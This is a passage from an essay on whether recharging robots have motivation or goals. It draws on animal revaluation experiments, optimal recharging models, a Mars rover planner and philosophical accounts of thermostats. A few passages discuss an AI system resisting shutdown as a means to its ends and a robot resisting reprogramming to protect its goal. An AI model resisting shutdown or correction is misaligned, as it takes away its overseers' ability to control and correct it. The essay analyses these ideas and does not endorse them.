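3. They put the rat back with the lever and record how much it presses, but give it no food.

Withholding the food is essential because otherwise the rat could learn from the nasty taste to stop pressing. A rat that presses less from the start must have combined two things it learned separately: that the lever produces this food, and that this food is now bad. Rats often press less after moderate training. After long training they may keep pressing, and psychologists then call the pressing a habit. Some psychologists describe a habit as "autonomous", meaning that it no longer depends on the value of its outcome, but in McFarland's terms it looks more like the behaviour of an automaton.

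Other experiments leave the food alone and change the animal's need for it. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a blog post on the neuroscience of motivation, describes changing an animal's hunger, for instance, to see whether its behaviour takes the change into account. The post adds that the writer's children do badly at this. When they miss a meal, they become grumpy instead of hungry, and their first bite comes as a shock. Rats may also need a first bite. In one set of experiments, thirstier rats favoured the action whose reward they had already tried when very thirsty. Their greater thirst did not automatically raise the value of a reward they had never tried in that state.

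A fair test of a robot must therefore give it a chance to register the new value before it chooses. Suppose a robot uses two chargers, at the east and west ends of a warehouse. The experimenter cuts the power to the east charger, wheels the robot there by hand and lets its voltmeter record that docking has no effect. The robot then patrols near the east end until its battery runs low. Only the first charger it heads for counts, since a later change might come from repeated failure. An identical robot goes through the same steps with the east charger still working, to show that moving the robot by hand did not cause the difference.

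A robot whose trigger always sends it to the nearest charger will go east, while one that predicts what docking will do, and updates its predictions from its own readings, should go west. The robot has to receive the new information through its normal sensors or messages. The test forbids reprogramming, which includes an engineer marking the east charger as dead in the program.

A different change is needed to distinguish the look-up robot from the weighing robot. The warehouse owner could station a technician on site all night, reducing the cost of a flat battery from £2,000 to £100, and announce this over a message channel that both robots already receive. On a quiet night, the weighing robot should now accept a 20 per cent added risk of a flat battery to gain £20 worth of patrolling, so it would stay out until its battery was well below 11.3 volts. With a possible burglar at the window,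 it would stay until its battery died. The look-up robot would still leave at the voltages in its table, because the table has no entry for technicians.

A robot can fail the test even though it evaluates consequences. If its calculations include a fixed assumption that docking always fills the battery, it will weigh its options and still go to the dead charger. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know that a petrol station closed yesterday has a good motive for going there. Before concluding that a robot has only a trigger, the experimenter must therefore check that the robot registered the charger's failure and could use that information.

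A robot can also pass without evaluating anything. A programmer who knew about the dead charger test could add a rule that removes any charger from the list if the voltage has not risen after five minutes. The robot would then go west, but only because it had a second trigger. It would probably fail the test with the technician, so experimenters need to try several kinds of change, preferably ones the programmer did not foresee. Each pass makes it less likely that a fixed rule explains the behaviour, though no number of passes rules it out. With a robot, the experimenter can find out by reading the program, at least if it is as simple as the patrol robot's.

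Each result applies to only one decision. A rat, for example, may press a lever out of habit but still choose its food with care. Similarly, a patrol robot with a route planner may pass a revaluation test on routes but fail one on whether to go at all. The mechanism argument therefore holds for the patrol robot's decision to recharge, but it cannot show that every robot with a voltage trigger is an automaton in everything it does.

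A robot can fail the test and still be well designed. *Intelligent Behaviour in Animals and Robots*, which McFarland co-wrote, treats intelligence as a property of behaviour in a particular environment. According to a review in Times Higher Education, the book's imagined house-cleaning robot needs only simple mechanisms that suit its tasks, not sophisticated cognitive ones. By that standard, a voltage trigger that keeps a robot supplied with power could be part of intelligent behaviour without making the robot autonomous.

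McFarland is just as cautious about animals. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* he questioned whether scientists who study animal behaviour need the idea of goal-directed behaviour at all. The OUPblog extract from his later book describes how his dog, Border, asks to go out by coming to him, yipping and staring instead of going to the door. He is tempted to credit her with some cognitive ability, but elsewhere in the book he concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to say whether she has explicit beliefs.

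## The work-and-recharge robot: when a fixed threshold is the best choice

In some jobs, a robot that weighed every consequence of recharging would arrive at a fixed threshold and never have reason to change it. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, derived such a threshold for a robot that alternates between working and charging. They asked how low the robot's battery should get before it recharges, and how long it should charge before returning to work.

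### Two sites and a price on delay

The robot's world consists of a charger and a work site some distance apart. At any moment the robot is charging, driving to work, working or driving back. It can charge only at the charger and earn only at the work site, and if its battery runs out anywhere but at the charger, it never moves or earns again. The battery fills and drains at constant, known rates.

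Each second of work earns one unit of reward, but delay makes the reward worth less. A second of work done *t* seconds from now counts for βᵗ, where β, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.97, a 23-second delay halves the value of a second of work. At β = 0.9997, halving it takes a delay of nearly 39 minutes. The right β depends on how urgent the job is. People can wait a day or two for geological data from Mars, but trapped miners can't wait that long for a rescue robot.

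Wawerla gives several reasons for discounting a robot's rewards. Discounting makes the robot's decisions reflect its owner's need to recoup an investment, and it accounts for the fact that every robot eventually breaks down. It also makes it possible to compare how much different policies earn, because without discounting any robot that works forever earns an infinite total.

### When to stop working

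Suppose the robot is at work and has more charge than it needs for the drive back. It can leave now or work for one more second. The extra second brings reward immediately but delays every later shift by a second. If the robot could work forever without a break, it would lose exactly as much reward from a one-second delay as it gains from one second of work now. Its actual future includes long gaps for driving and charging, so the robot loses less from the delay than it gains from the extra second. It should therefore work the extra second. The same reasoning applies every second until the robot has just enough charge to get back.

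Once the robot has less charge than it needs for the drive back, it can no longer reach the charger, so it might as well use what remains for work. The best threshold for switching from work to recharging is therefore either the charge needed for the drive back or zero.

To choose between them, the robot or its designer must compare two totals. Let the robot charge for *c* seconds, drive for *d* seconds each way and work for *w* seconds. Let k1 be the rate at which charging fills the battery, divided by the rate at which work drains it, and let k2 be the rate at which driving drains it, again divided by the rate for work. The charge left after travel pays for

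*w* = k1 × *c* − 2 × k2 × *d*

seconds of work, and a full cycle lasts *T* = *c* + 2*d* + *w* seconds. A robot that starts at the charger with an empty battery earns the following in its first shift:

R0 = βᶜ⁺ᵈ × (1 − βʷ) / ln(1/β)

The first factor discounts for the wait before the shift begins, and the rest adds up the value of the work, which shrinks from moment to moment. Each later shift is worth βᵀ times the one before it. A robot that keeps going back to recharge therefore earns

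R∞ = R0 + βᵀ × R0 + β²ᵀ × R0 + … = R0 / (1 − βᵀ)

A robot that runs flat earns R0 plus a bonus, because the charge it would have used to drive back pays for another *h* = k2 × *d* seconds of work. Its total is

R_rip = R0 + βᶜ⁺ᵈ⁺ʷ × (1 − βʰ) / ln(1/β)

where "rip" presumably stands for "rest in peace". If R_rip is at least as large as R∞, the robot should run flat. Otherwise it should go back to the charger.

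The robot needs to make this comparison only once. With this form of discounting, the future after the thousandth shift is a scaled-down version of the future after the first, so the better choice stays the same. The best policy is therefore a fixed threshold, and the robot gains nothing by reconsidering it as long as conditions don't change.

### How long to charge

If the robot has only one shift to do, an extra second of charging pays for k1 more seconds of work at the end but postpones the whole shift by a second. The gain and the loss balance when the last moment of work is worth 1/(1 + k1) of the first. The best charging time is therefore

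*c* = [ln(1 + k1) / ln(1/β) + 2 × k2 × *d*] / k1

The first term in the square brackets is the best shift length, and the second covers the travel. For a robot that works shift after shift, Wawerla and Vaughan found no such formula, because the charging time affects every later cycle. They suggest calculating R∞ for each charging time the robot's fuel gauge can distinguish, which for their robot meant fewer than 3,000 calculations.

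Their paper gives a best charging time of 86.6 seconds for k1 = k2 = 0.5, β = 0.97 and a drive of 85 seconds, but the formula gives 196.6. The printed figure can't be right, because at these rates a second of charging supplies only enough energy for a second of driving, so the round trip alone requires 170 seconds of charging. The formula would give 86.6 for a drive of 30 seconds. The error seems to be only in the example, since the formula reproduces a charging time that the paper reports later for a different β. Wawerla's thesis uses another example, with k1 = 1, and its answer of 107.8 seconds agrees with the formula.

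### One robot, two discount factors

With the corrected charging time of 196.6 seconds, the robot works for 13.3 seconds per shift and completes a cycle in about 380 seconds. It spends most of its time travelling and charging because the work uses a lot of power and the drive is long. If it doesn't drive back, it saves enough charge to work for another 42.5 seconds, more than three times its normal shift.

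| β | Time for work to lose half its value | Run flat once (R_rip) | Recharge forever (R∞) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 23 seconds | 2.45 × R0 | 1.00 × R0 | Run flat |
| 0.9997 | 39 minutes | 4.17 × R0 | 9.28 × R0 | Recharge |

Both rows use the same charging and working times, although R0 is far smaller at the lower β. At β = 0.97, the second shift is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of the first, so a robot that drives back loses 42.5 seconds of work and gains almost nothing. At β = 0.9997, the second shift is worth 89 per cent of the first, and the later shifts together are worth far more than the bonus.

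With these times, the better choice changes at a β of about 0.9993. If the robot also uses the best charging time for each β, it changes at 0.9979, where work loses half its value in five and a half minutes.

Running flat in this example is only the better of two poor plans, because the robot has charged for a return trip it will not make. If it is not going to return, it should charge for only 111.6 seconds. It would then reach the work site 85 seconds earlier and, at β = 0.97, earn more than five times as much. A thorough evaluation would therefore decide together when the robot should leave the charger and whether it should return, because the best time to leave depends on whether it will come back.

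### The simulated Chatterbox

Wawerla and Vaughan tested the model on a simulated version of Chatterbox, a robot their university had built on a commercial base. It drew 2 amps while driving and 4 while working, and charged at 2 amps, so k1 and k2 were both 0.5. The drive between the charger and the work site, through an office-like building, took about 85 seconds and varied by up to six seconds either way.

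With β at 0.9997, they simulated the robot working and recharging for 50,000 seconds per run, with a different charging time each run. The model predicted that 1,219 seconds of charging would earn the most, and the best time in simulation was 1,170 seconds, a difference of 4 per cent. For a single shift, the prediction was 2,872.7 seconds and the simulated best was 2,880. They also simulated both policies, recharging and running flat, at a range of discount factors, and the better policy changed close to the predicted value of 0.9979.

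These results support the calculations, but the simulation shared the model's main simplifications. For example, the simulated battery charged at a constant rate, whereas a real one may charge more slowly as it fills. Driving times varied slightly, so a robot with exactly enough charge for an average drive would sometimes stop short of the charger. The researchers had to give it a little spare charge, so in practice the lower threshold is the charge needed for an average drive plus a margin for longer ones.

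The best charging times are also surprisingly short. Chatterbox would need 5,040 seconds to fill its 2.8 amp-hour battery at 2 amps, so a robot that charges for 1,219 seconds starts each shift with its battery about a quarter full. Roboticists generally assumed that a robot should charge fully whenever it docks. The patrol robot roughly follows this rule by charging until its battery reaches 14.0 volts, which may be the less sensible of its two thresholds.

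### When the distance changes

A fixed threshold works well for Chatterbox because the drive back to the charger always uses about the same amount of charge. Wawerla and Vaughan studied a robot whose distance from the charger kept changing, in a comparison first published in 2007 and described in Wawerla's thesis. The robot had to visit a series of sites in a set order, as a robot boat might when sampling plankton. Before each leg, it chose whether to go straight to the next site or stop at the charger on the way. If it ran out of charge away from the charger, it could stand still and recharge slowly from solar cells.

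They compared three rules:

- **Fixed threshold:** go to the charger if the battery holds less than the robot would need to get there from the most distant site.
- **Adaptive threshold:** before each leg, calculate the charge needed to reach the next site and then the charger, and recharge first if the battery holds less.
- **Rate-maximising rule:** estimate how much energy per second a trip to the charger would gain now, and how much it would gain on each later leg within reach. Go now only if no later opportunity, including the solar cells, offers a better rate.

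The third rule comes from a model of how animals choose food. The researchers also had a computer check every possible sequence of charging stops to find the true optimum, but this is practical only for short routes.

| Rule | Time for one five-site route | Average excess over the best time, 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 6,955 seconds | 47.5 |
| Adaptive threshold | 5,742 seconds | 12.8 |
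| Rate-maximising | 4,544 seconds | 0.6 |
| Best possible | 4,446 seconds | 0 |

The averages come from 83,300 trials per rule, with different layouts, batteries and charging rates. Wawerla gives no unit for them but discusses similar figures as percentages. On the five-site route, the robot with the fixed threshold went back to the charger after every site because it always kept enough charge to return from the most distant one. The rate-maximising rule also worked well with inaccurate estimates. Its average excess rose only to 1.6 when the energy needed for driving differed from the robot's estimates by up to 70 per cent.

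The comparison probably exaggerates the disadvantage of a fixed threshold, since the researchers chose a cautious one and did not search for the best. Still, no single threshold could suit both a site next to the charger and one at the far end of the lake. In the 2008 model, the work site never moves, so an adaptive threshold for the drive back would be the same on every shift, and a fixed threshold set to that value would work just as well.

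### Who did the evaluating

Like the patrol robot, a robot that follows Wawerla and Vaughan's threshold leaves for the charger by comparing its remaining charge with a stored number, and it evaluates nothing when it does so. But somebody may have calculated that number by comparing every future shift with the alternative of running flat, and the program would be the same if they had guessed it.

*MDP-based Energy-aware Task Scheduling for Battery-less IoT* (Jahanbazi, Ashraf and López, 2025) studies small wireless sensors that, like EcoBot-II, store the energy they gather in a capacitor. In each reporting cycle, a sensor has to take a measurement, process it and transmit the result. If it starts a task too soon, it may lose power halfway through, and if it waits too long, it may run out of time for the remaining tasks. The researchers modelled this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical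 description of repeated choices with uncertain results, and proved that the best long-term policy is to start each task when the voltage reaches a set level, which depends on the stage of the cycle. The sensor then only has to check its voltage and its place in the cycle.

*Optimal control of end-user energy storage* (2012) contains a similar proof for a customer's storage battery. The best policy is to charge below one level, discharge above another and do nothing in between. Both levels depend on the other conditions in the model, and they are the same if the battery wastes no energy.

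A full evaluation can also lead a robot to ignore its battery. *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process* (2023) uses a textbook problem about a can-collecting robot that receives a reward of 0.9 for each round of searching. If it searches on a low battery, it has a one-in-five chance of running flat and needing a rescue, which carries a penalty of 1. With a discount factor of 0.8 per round, the best policy is to search whatever the battery level. Starting from a low battery, this policy is worth 3.18, compared with 3.10 for recharging whenever the battery is low and 2 for standing and waiting for cans. A rescue penalty of 1.2 would be enough to make recharging better. An observer who saw the robot search on a low battery might easily conclude that nobody had considered recharging.

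Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether an evaluation took place, or where. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) draws a general distinction between the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve and an objective that the system itself uses to choose. Arguably, even a bottle cap has the first kind, since its behaviour can be described as serving the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

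Engineers often move evaluation to the design stage. *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024) describes a method for controlling a satellite's orientation. A computer divides the possible states into regions and works out the best control rule for each in advance. During operation, the controller finds the region that contains the current state and applies the stored rule. The stored set of regions and rules is a much larger version of the look-up robot's table of voltages.

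The difference between design time and run time is central to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most software trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) the same way, because the training process adapts to a change in the environment but the finished policy usually does not.

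*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also denies that a thermostat is an agent, because a thermostat compares the temperature with a setpoint it cannot revise.

The definition distinguishes between recharging robots that would behave identically on an ordinary day. One robot uses a threshold calculated by its engineer. A second measured its own energy use and driving times, calculated a threshold on its first morning and stored it. A third repeats the calculation before every shift. If someone moves the work site while all three are charging, so that the drive takes 170 seconds instead of 85, each robot can detect the change on its way to work.

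The robot that recalculates will save twice as much charge for the drive back. The other two will leave work with enough for 85 seconds and stop halfway. The robot that calculated its own threshold once fails in the same way as the one whose engineer calculated it. On McFarland's strict definition, the robot that set its own threshold was motivated when it did so, but its later departures are automatic, like the lever-pressing of an overtrained rat.

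The mechanism argument therefore needs to specify when the evaluation must happen. A reasonable middle position is that the robot must be able to reconsider its policy when it learns something relevant. Accepting an evaluation at any time by anyone would make every well-designed thermostat motivated. Requiring the robot to repeat the whole calculation at every moment would rule out most human decisions, since people also settle on a policy and stick to it. The patrol robot can't reconsider its threshold, however carefully its engineer chose 11.5. Responding to current conditions is not enough either. Wawerla and Vaughan point out that McFarland and Spier's rule, which multiplies deficit by cue, responds to them without looking ahead.

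### Self-sacrifice by changing one number

In Wawerla and Vaughan's model, the job, the robot's construction and the environment determine everything except β, which they suggest the owner can use as a "control variable" to fine-tune the robot's behaviour. In the worked example, the robot returns to its charger after every shift when β is 0.9997. If the owner lowers β to 0.97, the same robot, with the same program and battery, works until it stops for good.

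The robot has no wish to survive that its owner would have to override. It returns to the charger only to be able to work later shifts, so returning loses its value when those shifts do. Wawerla and Vaughan acknowledge that the robot and its owner are indifferent to how long the robot lasts, which they call a key difference between robots and animals. Wawerla compares the Pacific salmon, which reproduces once and dies, with most mammals, which can reproduce repeatedly. But unlike the robot, a salmon has no owner who could change its strategy from one season to the next.

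*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) distinguishes two reasons an AI system might resist being shut down. The system may need to keep running to achieve something else, and here the paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Or it may treat staying on as an end in itself. The recharging robot has only the first reason, so it preserves itself only as long as its work is worth doing. A designer could add a reward for staying charged, but the owner could then adjust that reward too.

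β may not represent the robot's own impatience. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat the discount factor as part of an agent's preferences, while in reinforcement learning the user often chooses it, partly to make the calculations converge. *Why wait?* (2026) describes artificial agents trained in this way as impatient by design, and looks for ways to derive discount rates from an agent's circumstances instead of assuming them. A rescue robot, for instance, might estimate β from how quickly trapped miners' chances of survival were falling. It could then have good reasons for running out of battery beside them that did not depend on a value its owner had chosen, but those reasons would still depend on somebody's decision that the miners' survival was what counted.

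A robot could therefore recalculate its threshold every second and pass every revaluation test that involved a dead charger or a longer drive, while its owner still controlled whether it ever came back. It would fail badly by McFarland's standard, under which no outsider can know enough to control an autonomous agent. The origin argument would also apply, since the owner supplies the number that determines the robot's priorities. A human night watchman also responds to incentives and might stay late for double pay, but he has his own reasons for wanting to get home, and his employer cannot remove them by changing a setting.

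## A planetary rover and a thermostat: accounts on which a threshold is enough

McFarland's strict definition excludes the patrol robot because nothing in it evaluates what recharging will lead to. Some computer scientists, however, call a robot autonomous if its falling battery leads it to form a goal that nobody gave it, and some philosophers are willing to say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. On these less demanding accounts, the patrol robot needs little or no extra machinery to have goals, although its programmer may still have chosen them.

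### A rover that generates goals

Most planning software waits for a person to supply a goal and then works out how to achieve it. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* describes a Mars rover that also generates goals while carrying out a plan, so that it can do useful work when out of contact with Earth. Its control system, MADbot (short for Motivated And Goal Directed Robot), contains several motivations, each of which tracks something about the rover, such as its battery charge, the time since its last panoramic picture, or the distance travelled since it last checked its position.

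Each of the rover's motivations has a name, a value and an importance. The value of "conserve-energy" tracks the battery level, rising when the rover recharges and falling as it works. When the value drops below 40 out of 100, the system generates a goal to recharge. The importance depends on the rover's situation and is meant to settle conflicts between motivations. For example, if a rover with a low battery comes across something interesting, recharging should matter more than taking a picture.

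In Coddington's worked example, a science team gives the rover two goals, to photograph two objects. The planner finds a series of eleven actions, and the rover sets off with a full battery. There are chargers at waypoints 1 and 5.

| Action | Charge left | Time since last panorama | Goal generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from waypoint 1 to 2 | 92 | 16 | |
| Drive to waypoint 3 | 82 | 36 | |
| Drive to waypoint 5 | 72 | 56 | |
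| Drive to waypoint 4 | 62 | 76 | |
| Calibrate the camera | 61 | 96 | |
| Photograph the first object | 56 | 116 | Take a panorama (threshold 100) |
| Take a panorama | 51 | 0 | |
| Calibrate the camera | 50 | 20 | |
| Drive to waypoint 5 | 40 | 40 | |
| Drive to waypoint 3 | 30 | 60 | Recharge (threshold 40) |

The last row starts the following cycle:

1. The motivation component detects that the charge is below 40 and generates the goal of a recharged battery.
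2. A controller passes this goal to the planner, together with the rover's current state.
3. The planner adapts the rest of the plan, which was to photograph the second object at waypoint 8, so that it includes a visit to a charger.
4. The rover carries out the new plan one action at a time.
5. Recharging resets the battery to 100 units, and conserve-energy generates no more goals until the charge drops below 40 again.

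After taking both photographs, the rover keeps generating goals to take panoramas, send pictures to its lander, check its position and recharge.

The table also shows a weakness that the rover shares with the patrol robot. On its second visit to waypoint 5, it was at a charger with exactly 40 units. It drove away because only a charge below 40 triggers the goal to recharge, and one leg later it had a goal to go back. The planner also has no information about how much charge each action uses, and Coddington reports that it often puts a new goal at the end of the plan. Here the rover would first go on to waypoint 8 and take its photograph, leaving 15 units for a 20-unit drive back to waypoint 5 by the same route. It would run out of charge halfway between waypoints 3 and 5.

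### Coffee cups, robots and bank robbers

Coddington had earlier worked on motivated planning with Michael Luck, a computer scientist whose definition of autonomy suits the rover well. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, sort things into three nested classes:

- An **object** is anything with features and abilities.
- An **agent** is an object with at least one goal, which may be somebody else's.
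- An **autonomous agent** is an agent that also has motivations, meaning desires or preferences that can lead it to generate goals.

A coffee cup is an agent while it is holding someone's coffee, but only an object when nobody has a use for it. A rock becomes an agent when a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs. Neither is autonomous, because neither can generate a goal. Unlike goals, motivations don't describe a state of affairs to bring about. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

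Luck and d'Inverno need the top class to avoid an infinite regress. The cup gets its goal from a person. If that person also had to get every goal from someone else, and so on, no goal could arise, so some agents must generate their own. Their example of a machine that does this is a robot that fits tyres to cars and has motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. When its power is low, hunger may replace the goal of fitting tyres with the goal of recharging. They conclude that the robot is autonomous because nobody imposes its goals on it. They also treat autonomy as all or nothing, whereas Castelfranchi holds that an agent is always autonomous from someone and about something.

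MADbot's rover meets the definition of an autonomous agent because it generated the goal of recharging without being asked; the science team had requested only two photographs. Yet the goal was triggered in the same way as the patrol robot's, by comparing a reading with a fixed number. The definition does not rule this out, since its mathematical version requires only that an agent have at least one motivation and does not specify what a motivation consists of. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe suggest that a motivation may need to exceed a threshold before the agent acts on it.

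The patrol robot may qualify too. Luck and d'Inverno allow a robot's goal to be implicit in the design of its hardware or software, so one could describe the 11.5-volt rule as a hunger that generates a goal of charging. A critic could reply that the rule generates only a movement, because a goal must be something the robot can find different ways to achieve.

The rover falls short of the fuller theory in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998), though. In that theory, an autonomous agent has a store of possible goals and adopts those that would do most for its motivations, given the goals it already has. The rover in Coddington's worked example can generate goals, but each motivation leads to one fixed goal, and Coddington leaves the choice between competing goals to further research. Luck and colleagues add that an autonomous agent takes on someone else's goal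 only if doing so serves its own motivations. If Michael asks Steve to help him write a paper, Steve may refuse. Coddington describes no way for the rover to refuse a goal from the science team.

### What the planner adds

The planner does affect how the rover recharges. In MADbot, one component creates the goal of a recharged battery and another uses that goal to search for a plan. There is therefore a stronger case for calling this goal a representation in McFarland's sense than for calling the patrol robot's figure of 14.0 volts one, and a stronger case for calling the rover goal-directed.

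In a revaluation test, the rover would probably adapt where it recharges. If it registered that the charger at waypoint 5 was dead and removed it from its map, the planner could send it to waypoint 1. But whether it forms the goal of recharging depends only on its charge. It would form that goal at 39 units even if the last photograph were the most valuable of the mission. The planner gives the rover more executive autonomy, but the decision to recharge is still a contingency routine.

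Coddington also tried another design, in which the planner's description of the world includes the thresholds. Before adding a drive to the plan, the planner subtracts the energy the drive would use from the predicted charge, and rejects the drive if the result is below 40. If a rover with this design had reached waypoint 5 with 40 units, it would have had to recharge there, because any drive would have taken it below the threshold. It predicts its energy use in much the same way as the fleet software that estimates the energy needed for a trip to the charger.

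The design was hard to use. Of the three planning programs Coddington tried on the full problem, one found no plan, one ran out of time after half an hour, and one found a plan with unnecessary actions but no energy shortage. A less obvious drawback is that the budgeting rover has no goals except those people give it. It recharges only as a step in someone else's plan, so without a request from the science team it would have nothing to do.

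The budgeting rover is therefore more autonomous by McFarland's definition, because it does more to evaluate the consequences of its actions, while the original is more autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's, because it generates more goals. Motivational autonomy seems to require both abilities. Coddington proposes a hybrid that would budget for energy and position but still generate goals to take and transmit pictures. This would probably be the best of the three rovers, but recharging would no longer come from one of its motivations.

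### The thermostat's three beliefs

The argument that a threshold is enough without a planner is older than MADbot. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs. His thermostat turns the heating off when the room is a degree too warm, turns it on when the room is a degree too cold, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK).

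The philosopher John Searle found this absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his favourite exaggerated claim about computers and says he admires McCarthy's courage.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he also argued that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict its behaviour or repair it.

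He gave an example from his own heating. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck. This vocabulary separates faults that need different repairs. A technician who finds the patrol robot beside its charger with a dead battery could reason in the same way, checking the voltmeter if the robot "believed" its battery was full and the charger if it "tried" to charge and failed.

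McCarthy preferred to ascribe the smallest set of beliefs that accounts for a thing's behaviour, which for a stone is none. His thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on. It also doesn't need to understand what "too cold" means, because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. By these standards, the patrol robot can have a goal of keeping its battery charged. But the standards concern what a description conveys, so they apply equally well to a goal that somebody else has set on a dial.

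### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ties having beliefs and goals to being predictable. As the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* explains, we can predict what a computer will do by treating it as something designed for certain functions, which Dennett calls the design stance. We can also treat an organism, or sometimes even a thermostat, as a rational being with goals and relevant beliefs. He calls this the intentional stance, and we use it because it works. In his view, to have beliefs and goals is to be reliably predictable in this way, so the stance's success is not merely a sign of them.

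In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts the view that having a belief is an objective fact about what is inside a person, like having a virus, with the view that it depends on interpretation, like having style or talent. His own position combines elements of both, since he thinks the patterns in behaviour are real but an observer has to adopt the intentional stance to find them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his argument, recommends asking how far it makes sense to treat a system as an agent instead of whether it is one.

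The intentional stance doesn't help much with the patrol robot. Someone who assumes that it wants a charged battery will correctly predict that it heads for the charger when its voltage is low, but will wrongly expect it to top up before a long night and to give up on a dead charger. The two-line program gives the right answer every time and is hardly longer than the description in terms of wants. The intentional stance is more useful for the rover, whose route depends on where it is and what else it has to do. An observer who knows its goal and its map can often predict where it will go without running the planner.

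The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a reason to be stricter. An animal looks for food in many different ways and in response to many different signals, and one physical mechanism is unlikely to account for all of those behaviours and no others. Saying that the animal wants food identifies what they have in common. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so describing that mechanism already identifies what all the cases have in common, and there is no need to attribute a desire. The same is true of the patrol robot's departures for its charger and of the trigger for the rover's recharging goal.

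Some recent philosophy supports a low threshold for goals. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a thermostat may not have beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly has representations and goals, which people don't usually think require a mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares increasingly demanding theories of belief and desire and concludes that almost all of them allow AI agents built on language models to have both. One popular theory holds that to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions, and many versions of it do not require conscious experience.

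A thermostat has a few such dispositions, but the theory also covers how it would behave in circumstances that never arise. The thermostat would not close a window on a cold day or switch off a heater that had begun to cool the room. How many of these dispositions a system can lack and still have a desire is a matter of judgement, and the patrol robot lacks many of them.

### The robot that shoots at blue

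Scott Alexander, a blogger, argued in 2011 that ascribing goals to simple machines is a mistake from the start. The robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* has a threshold trigger, which fires its laser whenever the amount of blue in its camera image passes a set level. Alexander changes its surroundings:

- A grey projector displays a blue hologram. The robot shoots at the hologram, with no effect, and ignores the projector.
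- Someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue. The robot does nothing to stop them, and afterwards shoots at yellow things.

In Alexander's example, the robot still fires at a hologram after its intelligent module learns how holograms work, because the new knowledge plays no part in its decision to fire. This answers the objection that the robot is only misinformed, as a person who wanted to destroy blue objects might be if they shot at a hologram. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and that any goal of reducing blue belonged to the people who built it.

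The patrol robot would fail a similar test. If its voltmeter stuck at 12.5 volts, it would patrol until its battery ran out. Adding a module that modeled how voltmeters work would not help unless an engineer connected the module to the decision to recharge.

In the comments below the essay, a reader called Richard objects that saying a robot has no goal because it merely follows its program is like saying it has no goal because it is made of atoms. He thinks a goal is a quantity that a control system keeps close to a set value. A thermostat on a workbench appears only to react to temperature, but on a wall it keeps the air around its sensor at a constant temperature. If someone puts a candle next to it, the rest of the room gets colder. An observer who recorded only the candle and the cold would be puzzled until they discovered that the thermostat was controlling the temperature at its sensor.

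Richard's account fits the patrol robot better than it fits Alexander's blue-shooting robot. If the owner adds a floodlight that drains the battery twice as fast, the patrol robot will visit the charger more often and its voltage will stay within roughly the same range. It compensates for a disturbance, as a control system does. Alexander replies that nothing in the blue-shooting robot's program corresponds to the number of blue objects in the world. Richard thinks nothing has to, because shooting at blue things gets rid of them in the surroundings the robot was designed for.

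They disagree largely about how much of a system's behavior a goal has to influence. Alexander expects a robot with a real goal to protect that goal. He thinks a robot that truly wanted to kill terrorists would resist a hacker's attempt to reprogram it, since the change would leave more terrorists alive. This seems too strict as a general rule, because a person who wants coffee may happily let a friend talk them into tea. But his hologram example doesn't depend on that rule. It shows that a system can control a quantity in normal conditions while ignoring everything it knows about how to control it, and the mechanism argument relies only on this point.

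### Whose goal is it?

Richard also separates the robot's goal from its designers'. The designers may want to kill terrorists, but that doesn't stop the robot from having its own goal of controlling the amount of blue. Similarly, the warehouse owner wants the building guarded, while the patrol robot keeps its voltage within a certain range. The two goals can conflict, as when the robot leaves to charge while a burglar is at the window.

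That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks only the designer can have a goal, but it doesn't meet the origin argument, which concerns who installed the robot's priorities. Another commenter suggests that we use the word "goal" in related but different senses, since the designer and the robot work towards the same end but only the designer intends it. Luck and d'Inverno's theory doesn't meet the origin argument either. It ends the chain of borrowed goals at motivations, which it treats as innate, and doesn't require the agent to have chosen them. Luck and colleagues acknowledge that designers can build in suitable motivations to guide an agent's behaviour from within. They regard this as "on-board" control, and it would be odd to say that control disappears when the designer moves it inside the machine.

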